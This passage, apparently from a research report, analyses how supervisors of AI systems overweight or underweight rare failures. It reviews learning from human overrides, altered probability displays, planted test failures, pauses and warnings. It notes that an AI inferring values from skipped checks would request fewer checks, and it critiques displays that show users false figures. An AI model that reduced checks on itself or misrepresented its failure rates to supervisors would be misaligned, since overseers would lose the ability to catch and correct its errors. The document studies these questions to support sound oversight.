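The public faces a similar decision about automated vehicles, and a single death involving one can become national news. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked a representative sample of Americans how safe a ride-sharing car would have to be for them to ride in it. In their first study, which had 1,745 usable responses, only 11 per cent would accept a self-driving car that had 10 per cent fewer accidents than the average driver.

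This reluctance may come from people's confidence in their own driving rather than from overweighting the small chance of a crash. The median respondent thought that 66 per cent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Someone who believes this would expect a car that is 10 per cent safer than average to have more than two and a half times as many accidents as they do, and so would have reason to refuse the ride. Shariff and colleagues found that people who rated their own driving more highly demanded safer cars. But respondents couldn't rate themselves below average, and some may have misread the percentages.

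To measure algorithm aversion, the researchers asked half the sample about a human driver instead. People set a high standard for the human too. They were significantly more willing to ride with a human driver than with an automated one only at the higher safety levels (75 and 90 per cent fewer accidents). Distrust of automation therefore raises the standard somewhat, but people would demand much of that safety without it.

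Huang, Chorus and van Cranenburgh reached a similar conclusion by having people choose between hypothetical options. People gave a death caused by an automated vehicle more weight than one caused by a conventional vehicle, but the difference was much smaller than public debate suggests. Part of the difference arose because there had been very few deaths caused by automated vehicles, so each additional one stood out. The researchers expect the extra weight to shrink as such deaths become more common. They measured how people value a death, not the decision weight people give to its probability.

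Judging automated vehicles by their record is difficult because fatal crashes are rare. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. An automated fleet that was only as safe as human drivers would have a 61 per cent chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash. That chance would fall below 5 per cent only after about 300 million miles. Early in a fleet's life, then, neither a clean record nor a single death is strong evidence of its fatality rate. Minor crashes provide evidence sooner because they are more common, but a car that avoids them might still handle the most dangerous situations badly.

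A single crash can nonetheless reveal a lot about its cause. If a drunk driver kills someone, we learn little about other drivers. But Uber's designers had made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and every car running the same software would share that flaw. Many automated vehicles can therefore fail in the same conditions or after the same update. Even if the average number of deaths were the same as with human drivers, a society could reasonably give something up to avoid the risk of many deaths at once. Shared software also lets a company that finds a flaw correct it in every car.

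Accountability is another reason for a stricter standard. Several participants in the study by Freel and colleagues objected that an AI can't bear legal or moral responsibility for a mistake as a person can. People may also mind more about a risk that a company imposes on pedestrians who never agreed to it. These objections are about what a death means and who should answer for it, so people would still hold them even if they understood the probabilities perfectly. Clear liability rules might address some of these objections without making the car any safer.

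However, holding automated cars to a stricter standard could lead to more deaths overall. Shariff and colleagues cite a report in which the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, estimated that introducing the cars once they are 10 per cent safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are nearly perfect. Part of the reason is that engineers need data from cars on the road to improve them. The estimate depends on people being willing to use the cars, and a few early deaths could turn the public against them for years. Someone who expects such a backlash could favour waiting purely for safety reasons, even if they thought the backlash would be an overreaction.

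## Building the supervisor's weighting into AI systems

Engineers can use a supervisor's overrides as training data, changing the system so that it avoids whatever the supervisor stopped. This works if people override a system only when it is about to go wrong. But supervisors who overweight rare failures also override runs that would have gone well, and a system trained on those overrides will learn to avoid actions that were fine.

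*UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on robot learning, describes several methods that learn from human takeovers. RLIF gives the robot a negative reward, a score it learns to avoid, when a takeover starts. Sirius treats takeovers both as examples of the right action and as evidence of how much the person trusts the robot. If a supervisor takes over because they dread a one-in-1,000 failure, either method could mark a sound action as a mistake. To avoid this, designers need a model of why the person took over.

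### What a check implies about the loss

Suppose the designer of System A wants it to decide when to ask for a check. The designer knows that a check costs $5 and that the system fails once in 1,000 runs, but not how bad a failure would be for the supervisor. The supervisor also knows the failure rate, and checks every run.

If the supervisor takes probabilities at face value, the loss must be at least $5/0.001, or $5,000. If the supervisor instead follows Tversky and Kahneman's median curve for losses, the 0.001 chance of failure gets a weight of 0.0084, and the minimum loss falls to $5/0.0084, or about $590. The true loss in the running example is $2,000, which a designer who ignores weighting would wrongly rule out.

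A single decision to check gives only a lower limit on what a failure costs the supervisor. The designer could learn more by raising the cost of a check until the supervisor stops checking. With this curve and linear value, that would happen at about $17. A designer who ignored weighting would conclude that a failure costs the supervisor about $17,000. The system would prompt a $5 check whenever the failure rate was above one in 3,400, although the right threshold is one in 400.

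The size of the correction depends on the formula. Prelec's curve would lower the minimum loss to about $170, and Gonzalez and Wu's to about $140. Adding Tversky and Kahneman's curved value function to their weighting curve would raise it to about $1,140. So a designer who knows that people overweight small probabilities could still misjudge the loss by a large factor.

### A noisily rational person

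Designers seldom assume that people always choose the best option. The usual model in robotics is a noisily rational person, who chooses better options more often but sometimes slips. If *R*(*a*) is the expected reward of an action *a*, the probability that the person chooses it is

P(*a*) = exp[θ*R*(*a*)] / Σ exp[θ*R*(*a*′)],

where the sum covers every available action. The parameter θ measures how consistent the person is. At zero they choose at random, and as θ rises they choose the best option more and more reliably.

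For System A, the expected reward is −$5 for checking and −$2 for skipping. If θ is 0.2, the model predicts a check 35 per cent of the time. No value of θ can raise this above 50 per cent, because noise can at most make the worse option as likely as the better one. If a system used this model to interpret a supervisor who checks nearly every run, it would have to conclude that the loss was larger than $2,000.

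Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, kept the noise but replaced the expected reward with the value from cumulative prospect theory. With the median curve and linear value, skipping the check on System A is worth about −$17 instead of −$2. With the same θ, the model then predicts that the supervisor will check about 91 per cent of the time, and the designer doesn't have to assume a larger loss.

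*MILE* (2025) instead treats the person deciding whether to intervene as a noisy expert who has a mental model of what the robot will do and considers both how good or bad the outcomes could be and the drawbacks of stepping in. This approach can represent a supervisor who wrongly predicts what the robot will do. To represent one who predicts correctly but overweights a small chance of failure, it would also need a decision weight.

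### Early experiments with robots and drivers

Kwon and colleagues asked 30 people online to imagine approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. They could stop and pay a fine for returning it late, or accelerate and risk a $500 ticket if the light turned red. The light would turn red 95 per cent of the time in some questions, which made stopping the better choice, and only 5 per cent of the time in others, which made accelerating better on average.

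Most people stopped in every condition. The two models fitted the choices equally well when a red light was likely, but only the prospect-theoretic model could account for them when it was unlikely, by inflating both the chance of a red light and the cost of the ticket. These drivers were in much the same position as System A's supervisor, and most of them also accepted a sure loss to avoid an unlikely larger one. But when the researchers made one option much better than the other, people chose it 93 per cent of the time, so the distortion mattered mainly in close decisions.

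Some questions gave the risk as "5%", and others said the light had turned red for 19 of the previous 380 cars. Most people stopped either way. This is consistent with the research on experience, because people read a description of the past cars rather than watching them go through the light.

In another experiment, people stacked cups with a robot arm. A stable tower never fell and earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80 per cent of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. Most of the 50 people in an online version preferred the stable tower. Ten more people then practised ten times in a laboratory and built a tower with each of two versions of the robot. They chose the stable tower in 75 per cent of trials. The version that modelled them as maximising their average score often reached for the cup they wanted. With the version that used prospect theory,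 they finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance.

The laboratory result shows that a robot can help more if it predicts that a person will depart from the option with the best average outcome. It doesn't show that the person overweighted anything, since a robot that simply expected everyone to prefer the stable tower would probably have done just as well. Prospect theory's better fit is also less impressive than it looks, because the theory has several more parameters to adjust and because the noisily rational model can do no better than predict an even split when most people choose the worse option. Kwon and colleagues warn that a robot with little data could overfit the richer model.

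With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters, the model predicts that people will choose the unstable tower, but they chose the stable one. The parameters give the 20 per cent chance of success a weight of 0.26, which makes the unstable tower worth 15.7 and the stable one 14.0. Lowering the exponent of the value function from 0.88 to 0.8 would make the model match people's choices without changing the weighting curve. The people in the laboratory had also learned the risk by building towers, and anyone who underweighted an unlikely success after that experience would choose the stable tower too.

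*Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2019) used recordings of 67 encounters in real traffic at a roundabout to predict whether a joining car would go ahead of the car already there or wait for it. The prospect-theoretic model was right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for a rule based on how soon each car would reach the point where their paths crossed. A neural network scored 97 per cent when clips from the same encounters appeared in both its training and its test data, but only 65 per cent on encounters it had never seen. The fitted γ was 0.67, close to Tversky and Kahneman's medians.

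The study doesn't establish that drivers weight probabilities much as Tversky and Kahneman's students did. The researchers didn't compare their model with one that used the same values and unweighted probabilities, so we can't tell how much the weighting contributed. They also didn't know what probabilities the drivers had in mind. They used their own formula to calculate, from the two arrival times, the chance that the other car would give way, and the fitted γ may partly correct for errors in that formula. The published equation also appears to apply the weight for the other car giving way to the outcome in which it doesn't, though this may be only a misprint.

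*Q-OIL* (2026), a more recent paper on robots, splits the model of the person into a rule for when they step in and a policy for what they do next. It studies real interventions and, based on them, makes the timing depend on the robot's progress over a stretch of time as well as its current state. Someone who steps in because a robot has stalled probably isn't thinking about a rare disaster. A designer who fitted a weighting curve to such interventions would get a value of γ, but it wouldn't measure how the person weights probabilities.

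### Planning over many steps

A supervisor's shift consists of many decisions. A planner that uses prospect theory can evaluate each step separately, or it can calculate the probabilities of the final outcomes and evaluate the whole plan at once, and these two methods can give opposite results.

A planner with the median curve for losses and linear value could evaluate 1,000 runs of System A separately or as a total. If it evaluates each run separately, it treats skipping a check as a $17 loss, so it checks every run and spends $5,000. If it evaluates the total, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure, a 26 per cent chance of at least two, and so on. The curve underweights the first of these chances and overweights the others. These distortions nearly cancel, so the planner treats skipping every check as a loss of about $2,160, close to the true average of $2,000, and skips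 them all.

*Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) analyses planners that evaluate a plan as a whole. A Markov decision process is a standard model of planning in which each action leads to a new situation with known probabilities. In the paper's example, someone finds a coupon for either a safe or a risky bet. The safe bet has a 95 per cent chance of winning €20. The risky one has a 51 per cent chance of winning €50, a 44 per cent chance of losing €5 and a 5 per cent chance of no change. The risky bet has the higher average, but the safe one ranks higher under prospect theory with its standard parameters. With two coupons, the plan with the highest average takes the risky bet twice, while the best plan under prospect theory takes one bet of each kind.

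They also prove that the best plan may have to include a random choice. This never happens with expected utility, because a coin toss between two plans is worth the average of their values, which can't exceed the better one. With prospect theory, the toss can be worth more than either plan. If γ is 0.61 and value is linear, a 60 per cent chance of $30 is worth about $14.20, and a 10 per cent chance of $75 about $14.00. Tossing a coin between them gives a 30 per cent chance of $30 and a 5 per cent chance of $75, worth about $16.30 in total. The combination is worth more because the toss halves both chances, and the weighting curve gives smaller chances more weight relative to their size.

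Evaluating whole plans also takes more computation. The running time of Brihaye and colleagues' algorithm can grow exponentially with the number of different final outcomes, though it grows much more slowly with the size of the decision process. A plan with only three or four possible outcomes is therefore much easier to evaluate than one with hundreds.

Their results are mathematical, so they don't show whether real supervisors think about single runs or whole shifts. Designers also have to decide whether the planner should predict the supervisor's choices or make them. Predicting that a supervisor will check System A on every run may help the planner work with that person. If the planner used the same run-by-run calculation to choose for the supervisor, it would waste $3 a run, and the supervisor might well object after seeing the total.

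*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) simulates repeated games between "AI" players that maximise expected utility and "human" players that follow prospect theory. The researchers say they don't aim to predict how humans and AI systems will behave. In the prisoner's dilemma, most pairings ended with the players betraying each other. This reveals little about probability weighting, because betrayal gives a higher payoff in each round whatever the other player does. In one pairing, a simulated human cooperated about 10 per cent of the time, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

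Some of the simulated humans knew the payoffs and assumed their opponent would make its best reply. They faced no uncertainty, so the researchers left probability weighting out of their decisions. Others learned from play how often their opponent made each move, then applied the 1992 curve to those frequencies. Real people who learn by playing may well underweight rare events, which the 1992 curve overweights.

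### What behaviour alone cannot reveal

The models so far all assume that people's biases take a particular form. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without such an assumption. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. The observer sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

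A supervisor who checks every run of System A might be any of these people:

- someone who takes probabilities at face value and puts the loss at $5,000 or more
- someone who puts the loss at $2,000 and overweights the chance of failure
- someone who doesn't care what happens and checks out of habit
- someone who wants the system to fail and always does what serves that aim worst.

Watching the same supervisor use other systems would not show which of the four explanations is right, because an observer who allows for any kind of bias can extend each one to fit the new behaviour.

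Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle the question either. Once an observer has a full description of what the supervisor does, adding "out of habit" takes hardly any more information, so that explanation is about as simple as possible. A realistic account has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates, which probably makes it longer. The observer also can't use simplicity to distinguish a person who wants to avoid failures from one who wants failures but chooses the actions least likely to cause them, since reversing both the goal and the planning adds almost nothing to the description.

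The argument depends on measuring simplicity in a "reasonable" programming language, and its claim that realistic accounts are more complex is a conjecture. Even so, it gives designers good reason to doubt that more data and a preference for simple models will reveal a supervisor's values. Designers need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are claims about what people want, or about what counts as roughly rational, that observation can't supply. One example, which few people would dispute, is that the supervisor doesn't want the system to fail.

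A designer can separate weight from value with the right data and a few more assumptions. The designer could ask the supervisor what they would pay to prevent a failure that is certain to happen, and what they would pay to remove a one-in-1,000 chance of the same failure. If value is linear and certainty gets a weight of 1, answers of $2,000 and $17 imply that the small chance has a weight of 0.0085. Answers of $17,000 and $17 imply no distortion. The designer must also assume that the loss is equally bad whether or not it was likely. This is false for a supervisor who dreads small risks in themselves. The supervisor also has to believe the stated rate, so the designer should ask whether they do.

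Designers could also try to learn the form of the bias from behaviour. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) examines this approach. Armstrong and Mindermann mention one attempt that starts with a noisily rational model and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational agent. But this starting point assumes that the agent is fairly close to rational.

A known bias can even make choices more informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person keeps away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so their path doesn't reveal which one they want. An optimist risks the hole and heads for the larger reward. Something similar could happen with System A if a check cost $20. A supervisor who took the failure rate at face value would skip the check whether a failure cost $1,000 or $4,000. One with the median curve would skip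 it at $1,000 and make it at $4,000, so a designer who knew the curve could infer from the choice which of the two losses the supervisor faced.

### Supervisors who learned the rate from experience

A designer who assumes the wrong probability weighting curve can do worse than one who assumes none. The table shows the cost of a failure that a designer would infer from each of two decisions when a check costs $5. The true cost of a failure is $2,000 in both cases.

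| Designer's assumption | Supervisor has read System A's failure rate and checks | Supervisor has learned System B's failure rate by using it and skips the check |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities at face value | Failure costs at least $5,000 | Failure costs at most $500 |
| Weighting curve for stated odds | Failure costs at least $590 | Failure costs at most $126 |

The curve corrects the inference about System A but makes the one about System B worse. A supervisor who knows System B only from experience has probably given its failures too little weight, and the curve corrects for too much weight.

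In a small-sample model, the supervisor instead judges System B by its last ten runs. Once the loss from a failure exceeds $50, a single remembered failure would be enough to prompt a check, so the supervisor would skip the same 90 per cent of checks however much larger the loss became. The skipped checks therefore reveal almost nothing about how much the supervisor cares about failures. An AI system that inferred the supervisor's values from them would conclude that failures hardly matter, and would ask for fewer checks.

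So a designer has to record how the supervisor learned the failure rate and, if possible, which outcomes they have seen. Erev's experiment suggests that a model that fits a supervisor who has just read the rate may no longer fit once they have used the system for a few days.

### Prospect theory in language-model training

Developers of language models also train them on people's judgements of their responses. *KTO* (2024), short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, is a method that needs only a label marking each response as desirable or undesirable, whereas some other methods need people to compare pairs of responses. *MR-Align* (2025), a paper on making models more factual, sets out the calculation. For a response *y* to a prompt *x*, it begins with

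*r*(*x*, *y*) = log [π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)].

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives this response, and π_ref is the probability under a fixed reference model. Training minimises the average of λ − *v*(*x*, *y*), where *v*(*x*, *y*) is the value of the response as a gain or loss relative to a baseline, and λ is a constant that keeps the result from being negative. If the model in training is twice as likely as the reference model to give a response, *r* is 0.69. If the baseline is 0.2, *r* is 0.49 above it, which counts as a gain if the response was desirable and as a loss if it wasn't.

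KTO takes its value function and reference point from prospect theory, but applies them to a change in the model's behaviour rather than to a sum of money or a risk of failure. In the paper's own experiments, KTO matched or outperformed methods that learn from pairs. The paper suggests that training methods of this kind work partly because they "reflect human biases in decision-making". That may be true, but good results are weak evidence for it, because a formula can improve training without describing the people who supplied the labels.

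A designer could use the same method on a supervisor's decisions, labeling approved runs desirable and overridden runs undesirable. But the calculation contains no probability of failure, so it would treat an override that prevented a likely failure the same as one made because the supervisor overweighted an unlikely failure.

*Humanline* (2025) assumes that people misjudge how likely a model is to produce each output, in the way prospect theory describes. It argues that to estimate how good a model seems to people, developers should sample outputs as often as people think they occur instead of as often as they actually occur. Its method samples outputs and rejects some so that the rest come closer to the perceived frequencies. The paper uses the same idea to explain why training on a model's own fresh outputs works better than training on stored outputs from another model, which are further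 from what people perceive.

The probability in Humanline is the chance that a model writes a particular response, so the method doesn't estimate the weight a supervisor gives to a failure. Even for responses, its curve may not suit every user. Someone who has used a chatbot for months knows its rare answers from experience, and may give them less weight than they deserve. To test this, researchers would have to compare how people react to a rare answer after reading how often it occurs with how they react after months of using the model. Better model performance after training with the curve wouldn't establish whether experienced users underweight rare answers.

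## Ways to correct the supervisor's weighting

Without changing the AI system, a designer can try to change what the supervisor sees, learns or has to decide. However, the two errors need opposite corrections. Anything that makes failure seem more likely will help a supervisor who leaves System B unchecked, but it will encourage one who checks System A needlessly to keep doing so. A supervisor who checks because of a preference or a reasonable doubt may need no correction.

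### Displays that undo the curve

If people treat a 90 per cent chance as if it were 80 per cent, a display could show 90 whenever the true figure is 80. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested this idea. They passed each probability through an approximate inverse of Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function,

w⁻¹(p) ≈ *p*^(1/γ) / [*p*^(1/γ) + (1 − *p*)^(1/γ)]^(1/γ),

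with γ set at 0.71, a value that an international survey had produced for Americans.

In one study, 150 online workers imagined planning an outdoor activity. They saw a neural network's forecast of rain, rated how likely they were to cancel, and then learned whether it had rained. In the other, 175 people played loan officers and rated how likely they were to approve each loan, before and after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Everyone judged 20 cases. One group saw the network's raw probabilities, and another saw calibrated ones, meaning that events forecast at 70 per cent happen about 70 per cent of the time. A third group saw the raw probabilities after the inverse function was applied, and a fourth saw the calibrated ones after the same adjustment.

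Calibration alone made little difference to how closely people's ratings followed the probabilities. The correlation was highest for calibrated figures with the inverse applied, and in both studies it was significantly higher than for either kind of unaltered figure. But people's ratings of trust in the system did not differ significantly between these four groups.

A higher correlation between people's ratings and the displayed figures doesn't show that the display corrected a distortion, because more extreme numbers could raise the correlation even if nobody had a weighting curve. Suppose the true chances of rain are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent, which the exact inverse of the curve turns into about 5, 26, 56, 82 and 97. If someone without the curve gives ratings equal to the displayed figure plus random variation with a standard deviation of 30 points, the correlation rises from 0.69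 to 0.75, because the numbers are further apart and the random variation matters less. For someone who does have the curve, it rises from 0.58 to 0.68.

A fifth group saw similarly altered probabilities, but the outcomes were random, and the group's ratings followed the displayed probabilities less closely. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, take this as evidence that the effect depends on the model's real accuracy and not just on the spread of the numbers. But people in this group could see that the forecasts were worthless, which is reason enough to ignore them. A better control would stretch accurate forecasts by a similar amount without following the inverse curve. In the loan study, applying the inverse to uncalibrated figures barely helped, which hints that stretching isn't enough.

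The studies also don't show that people made better decisions. Loan officers gained 10 cents for rating a loan 5 if the borrower repaid, and lost 10 cents if the borrower defaulted. A rating of 4 put only 5 cents at stake, and ratings of 1 and 2 were the equivalent bets on default. The best strategy was to rate a loan 5 if its chance of repayment was above 50 per cent and 1 if it was below. Someone whose ratings rose smoothly with the forecast would have tracked it closely but earned less. Nizri and colleagues report an average bonus of 31 cents across all participants, but don't break it down by display.

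### The cost of a false number

The main objection to such a display is that it shows people the wrong probability. It would show a 5 per cent risk of failure as about 1.6 per cent so that the risk feels like 5 per cent. System B's failure rate of one in 100 would appear as about one in 640, and System A's rate of one in 1,000 as about one in 17,000.

The display works as intended for a supervisor who has exactly the assumed curve and values money linearly. For a supervisor who takes numbers at face value, it creates the error it was meant to prevent:

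| Supervisor | True rates shown | Altered rates shown |
|---|---|---|
| Has a curve with γ = 0.71 | Checks both systems, wasting $3 a run on System A | Checks only System B, which is right |
| Takes probabilities at face value | Checks only System B, which is right | Checks neither, wasting $15 a run on System B |

Anyone with a γ above about 0.93 would also stop checking System B. A supervisor who calculated the expected loss would stop too, since a 1-in-640 chance of losing $2,000 works out to about $3.10, less than the $5 cost of a check. The display is even worse for supervisors who underweight failures after months of sound runs, because the printed rate may be their only remaining prompt to check.

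Users may also discover that the displayed failure rates have been altered. If the display shows 1.6 per cent and the true rate is 5 per cent, a supervisor can expect about five failures in 100 runs. Five or more would happen only about 2 per cent of the time if the display were accurate. A supervisor who noticed the discrepancy might mentally raise every figure, which would undo the correction, or stop believing any number from the same source.

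The approximate formula also fails at high probabilities, turning a 95 per cent chance into slightly more than 100 per cent. A designer would have to cap the figure at 100 per cent, which would present a system that fails once in 20 runs as certain to succeed. The exact inverse gives about 99 per cent, but a supervisor who reads "99 per cent accurate" would infer a failure rate of 1 per cent, while the same display would show the failure rate as 1.6 per cent.

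Telling supervisors that the display alters the figures would be more honest, but might stop the correction from working. It seems better to show the true rate with the two costs beside it, which for System A would be "$2 expected loss, $5 to check". The supervisor can still disagree about the loss or doubt the rate, and the numbers remain correct for anyone who uses them elsewhere.

### Showing people what happened

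Supervisors who neglect rare failures may not have seen enough of them. One remedy is to report the outcomes of more runs. Feedback can reveal errors that a user would otherwise never discover, as with the phishing aid that Chen and colleagues studied. But seeing a report in which nearly every run succeeded can also lead people to take more risk.

In *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries*, Yechiam, Rakow and Newell (2015) had 89 students choose 200 times between cells in two areas of a grid. A choice in the safe area usually cost 2 pence. A choice in the risky area usually cost 1 penny, but had a one-in-200 chance of losing 200 pence. The average cost was almost the same in the two areas, and the odds stayed on the screen throughout. On every other round, one group also saw a count of the outcomes in all 130 cells of each area.

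The students who saw these counts made 34 per cent more risky choices than those who saw only their own results. In another group, seeing one randomly chosen outcome from each area raised risky choices by 39 per cent. When the risky area had frequent small losses instead of a rare large one, the extra information made almost no difference.

A count of 130 cells has a 48 per cent chance of including at least one large loss, so a lack of examples can't explain the result. The students seem to have paid more attention to how many cells did well than to how much the bad ones lost. A dashboard that shows "129 of 130 runs succeeded" might reassure a supervisor in the same way. That could reduce needless checks on System A but also discourage checks on System B. It might work better to show total costs, such as about $20,000 for unchecked failures over 1,000 runs of System B, compared with $5,000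 for checks. The experiment didn't test summaries of this kind.

### Simulated runs

The supervisor could also watch simulated runs. *The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays* (Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley, 2013) compared four ways of explaining an investment's risk: numbers, simulated draws of its returns, graphs, and a "risk tool" that combined them. On average, people who used the risk tool put more of their money into the risky fund.

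A similar tool might reduce needless checks by a supervisor who overweights a stated failure rate, but it is less promising for one who already neglects failures. A short simulation would repeat the problem of small samples, since 100 simulated runs of System A would contain no failure 90 per cent of the time. The tool would need about 300 runs of System B or 3,000 of System A to have a 95 per cent chance of showing at least one failure.

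A designer could avoid an unrepresentative sample by showing supervisors a fixed set of 1,000 runs, with one failure for System A and ten for System B. But supervisors may still give rare failures too little weight after seeing the complete sample, as participants did in Barron and Ursino's experiment.

### Planted failures

Airports use a more direct method called threat image projection, which adds pre-recorded images of weapons or bombs to the X-rays of real bags during normal screening. Screeners get a message when they find or miss a planted image, and when they raise an alarm although no image was planted (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*). The planted images make targets more common and give screeners feedback, which real threats are too rare to provide.

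Planted failures mainly correct the low-prevalence effect. If they raised detection on System B from the rate Mitroff and Biggs found for the rarest items to the rate for more common ones, a $5 check would save $18.40 instead of $5.40. The $18.40 figure is an upper limit, because rarity may not explain the whole difference between those rates.

Planted failures could also correct underweighting that comes from experience. Suppose 10 per cent of System B's runs contain a planted failure, and the supervisor remembers planted and real failures equally well. The chance that the supervisor remembers no failure from the last ten runs falls from 90 to 31 per cent, so they make most of the checks they should. But with System A, the same supervisor would check about 66 per cent of runs, wasting almost $2 a run instead of 3 cents. The employer should therefore plant failures only where checks are worth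 making, and report the real failure rate separately.

The planted failures also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some projected images look artificial, which could undermine the method. A screener might learn to spot the editing rather than the bomb. The results would then also be unreliable for measuring performance, which Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues say is another reason airports use the technique.

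Anthropic's study of permission requests used planted dangers to measure how often people caught them. A coding agent could use simulated dangers to train users, telling them at once when they approve one. Users would need to know that these tests occur. The tests are meant to reduce approval fatigue, so they would have to be rare enough not to add much to it.

### Thresholds and pauses

A written threshold removes the decision weight from the choice. An employer can require a check whenever the failure rate exceeds one in 400. The supervisor then checks System B and not System A, regardless of their weighting curve or how many sound runs they remember. But the rule depends on accurate estimates, and the threshold must fall if a failure costs more than $2,000.

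A threshold also doesn't account for what the supervisor has noticed about a particular run. The employer could let supervisors depart from the rule if they record a reason first, then use the records to see whether the runs they chose to check failed more often. Better confidence scores would also help. *Beyond Accuracy*, a set of talk abstracts from 2025, describes a framework in which a less accurate AI can sometimes lead to better decisions if its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones more sharply. A supervisor of such a system could direct more of their checks to the runs most likely to fail.

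A system can make people pause before they decide whether to accept its advice. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), people answered science questions with advice from a simulated AI. Those whose trust was above 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds after seeing the advice before making a final decision. The wait reduced their acceptance of wrong advice and improved their accuracy. People with low trust saw a misleading ten-second message saying that the AI was thinking, although it was doing no extra reasoning. The message didn't improve their decisions.

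A ten-second pause, like a quick look at a permission request, can be worthwhile even when a full check isn't. But a supervisor who has to pause on every run may soon spend that time looking at something else.

### Warnings about AI error

A warning costs almost nothing, so it is a tempting remedy for over-reliance. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested several in a made-up medical task. People classified tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common, with advice from an AI that was wrong on 10 of 60 samples. Its errors were systematic, because it always got the same kind of sample wrong. Afterwards, people classified more samples without the AI. The table shows how often they got that kind of sample wrong. (The figures for the second experiment average two conditions.)

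| Experiment | What people read or received | Errors with AI | Errors after AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | No accuracy figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people) | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | Warning, but no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

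In the first experiment, the figure "20% wrong" seemed to work better than "80% correct", but the difference was not significant. In the second, a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes clearly helped. In the third, the same warning made no significant difference while the AI was giving advice. People with the warning and the AI still made eight times as many errors on these samples as people working alone.

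Vicente and Matute conclude from the third experiment that the warning helped people stop copying the AI's errors once the AI was off. The unwarned group then made significantly more errors than people who had never used the AI, and the warned group did not. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly, so the evidence for that benefit is weak.

Overestimating the AI's overall accuracy can't explain why people followed it. In the first experiment, participants who saw no accuracy figure later estimated its error rate at 22 per cent, above the true rate of 17 per cent. People may not have noticed which samples the AI got wrong, or may have assumed that it detected something they couldn't. A warning about the kind of sample it got wrong might therefore have helped more than a general one.

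The warnings didn't make people reject correct advice in the first experiment, but the task was so easy that people rarely needed advice. With a harder task, a warning might lead some people to override a system that is better than they are. A supervisor who already checks System A on every run doesn't need a reminder that it can fail.

### Assistance that adapts to trust

Srinivasan and Thomason tried to correct both errors by giving different people different help. After each of 30 problems, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors who made diagnoses this way accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong answers when their trust was high, compared with 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct answers when their trust was low, compared with 40 per cent otherwise.

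When trust was below 5, the adaptive system gave reasons why its answer might be right. When trust was above 8, it gave reasons why the answer might be wrong. The researchers also tested this with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, on science questions. These results cover cases in which the person at first disagreed with the model:

| | Ordinary assistant | Adaptive assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
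| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final answers correct when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Showing explanations all the time worked less well, and for the doctors, constant supporting explanations made decisions less accurate, which suggests that the timing mattered. However, the groups were small, with 30 people in each for the language model. The explanations may also have changed people's trust, and therefore which decisions counted as low-trust or high-trust, so the two columns may compare somewhat different people and questions.

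In ordinary use, a system would also need an estimate of how much the person trusts it. The researchers tried to infer trust from the outcomes of earlier problems, but none of their methods reliably identified when it was high or low. Asking people after every run would annoy them, and they could switch the assistant off. *Beyond Accuracy*, a collection of talks, includes a proposal for an assistant that predicts the user's annoyance before deciding whether to speak up.

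For rare failures, trust is also the wrong signal for an assistant to adapt to. A supervisor who has seen 1,000 runs of System A with one failure should trust it highly. If the assistant responded to that trust by arguing against every output, it would encourage the needless checks that the cost rule forbids. Srinivasan and Thomason themselves suggest comparing a person's trust with how trustworthy the system is.

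### Penalties that backfire

An employer can also fine supervisors for skipping checks. How often the fine is imposed may matter as much as its size. Suppose a supervisor judges System B by its last ten runs. If every skipped check brings a $6 fine, skipping costs more than the $5 check on each of those runs, so the supervisor always checks. A $600 fine for one skipped check in 100 has the same average cost. But 82 per cent of the time, the last ten runs will include neither a fine nor a failure, and the supervisor will go on skipping.

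Frequent penalties can themselves cause harm if people have an even worse option. In *Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors*, Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues (2020) had people choose repeatedly between three buttons and showed them the results of all three. The safe button never lost points. A moderately risky button gave 2 points minus a tax, but had a 3 per cent chance of an "accident" that took away 20 points. A very risky button gave 1.5 points with no tax, but had a 6 per cent chance of an accident.

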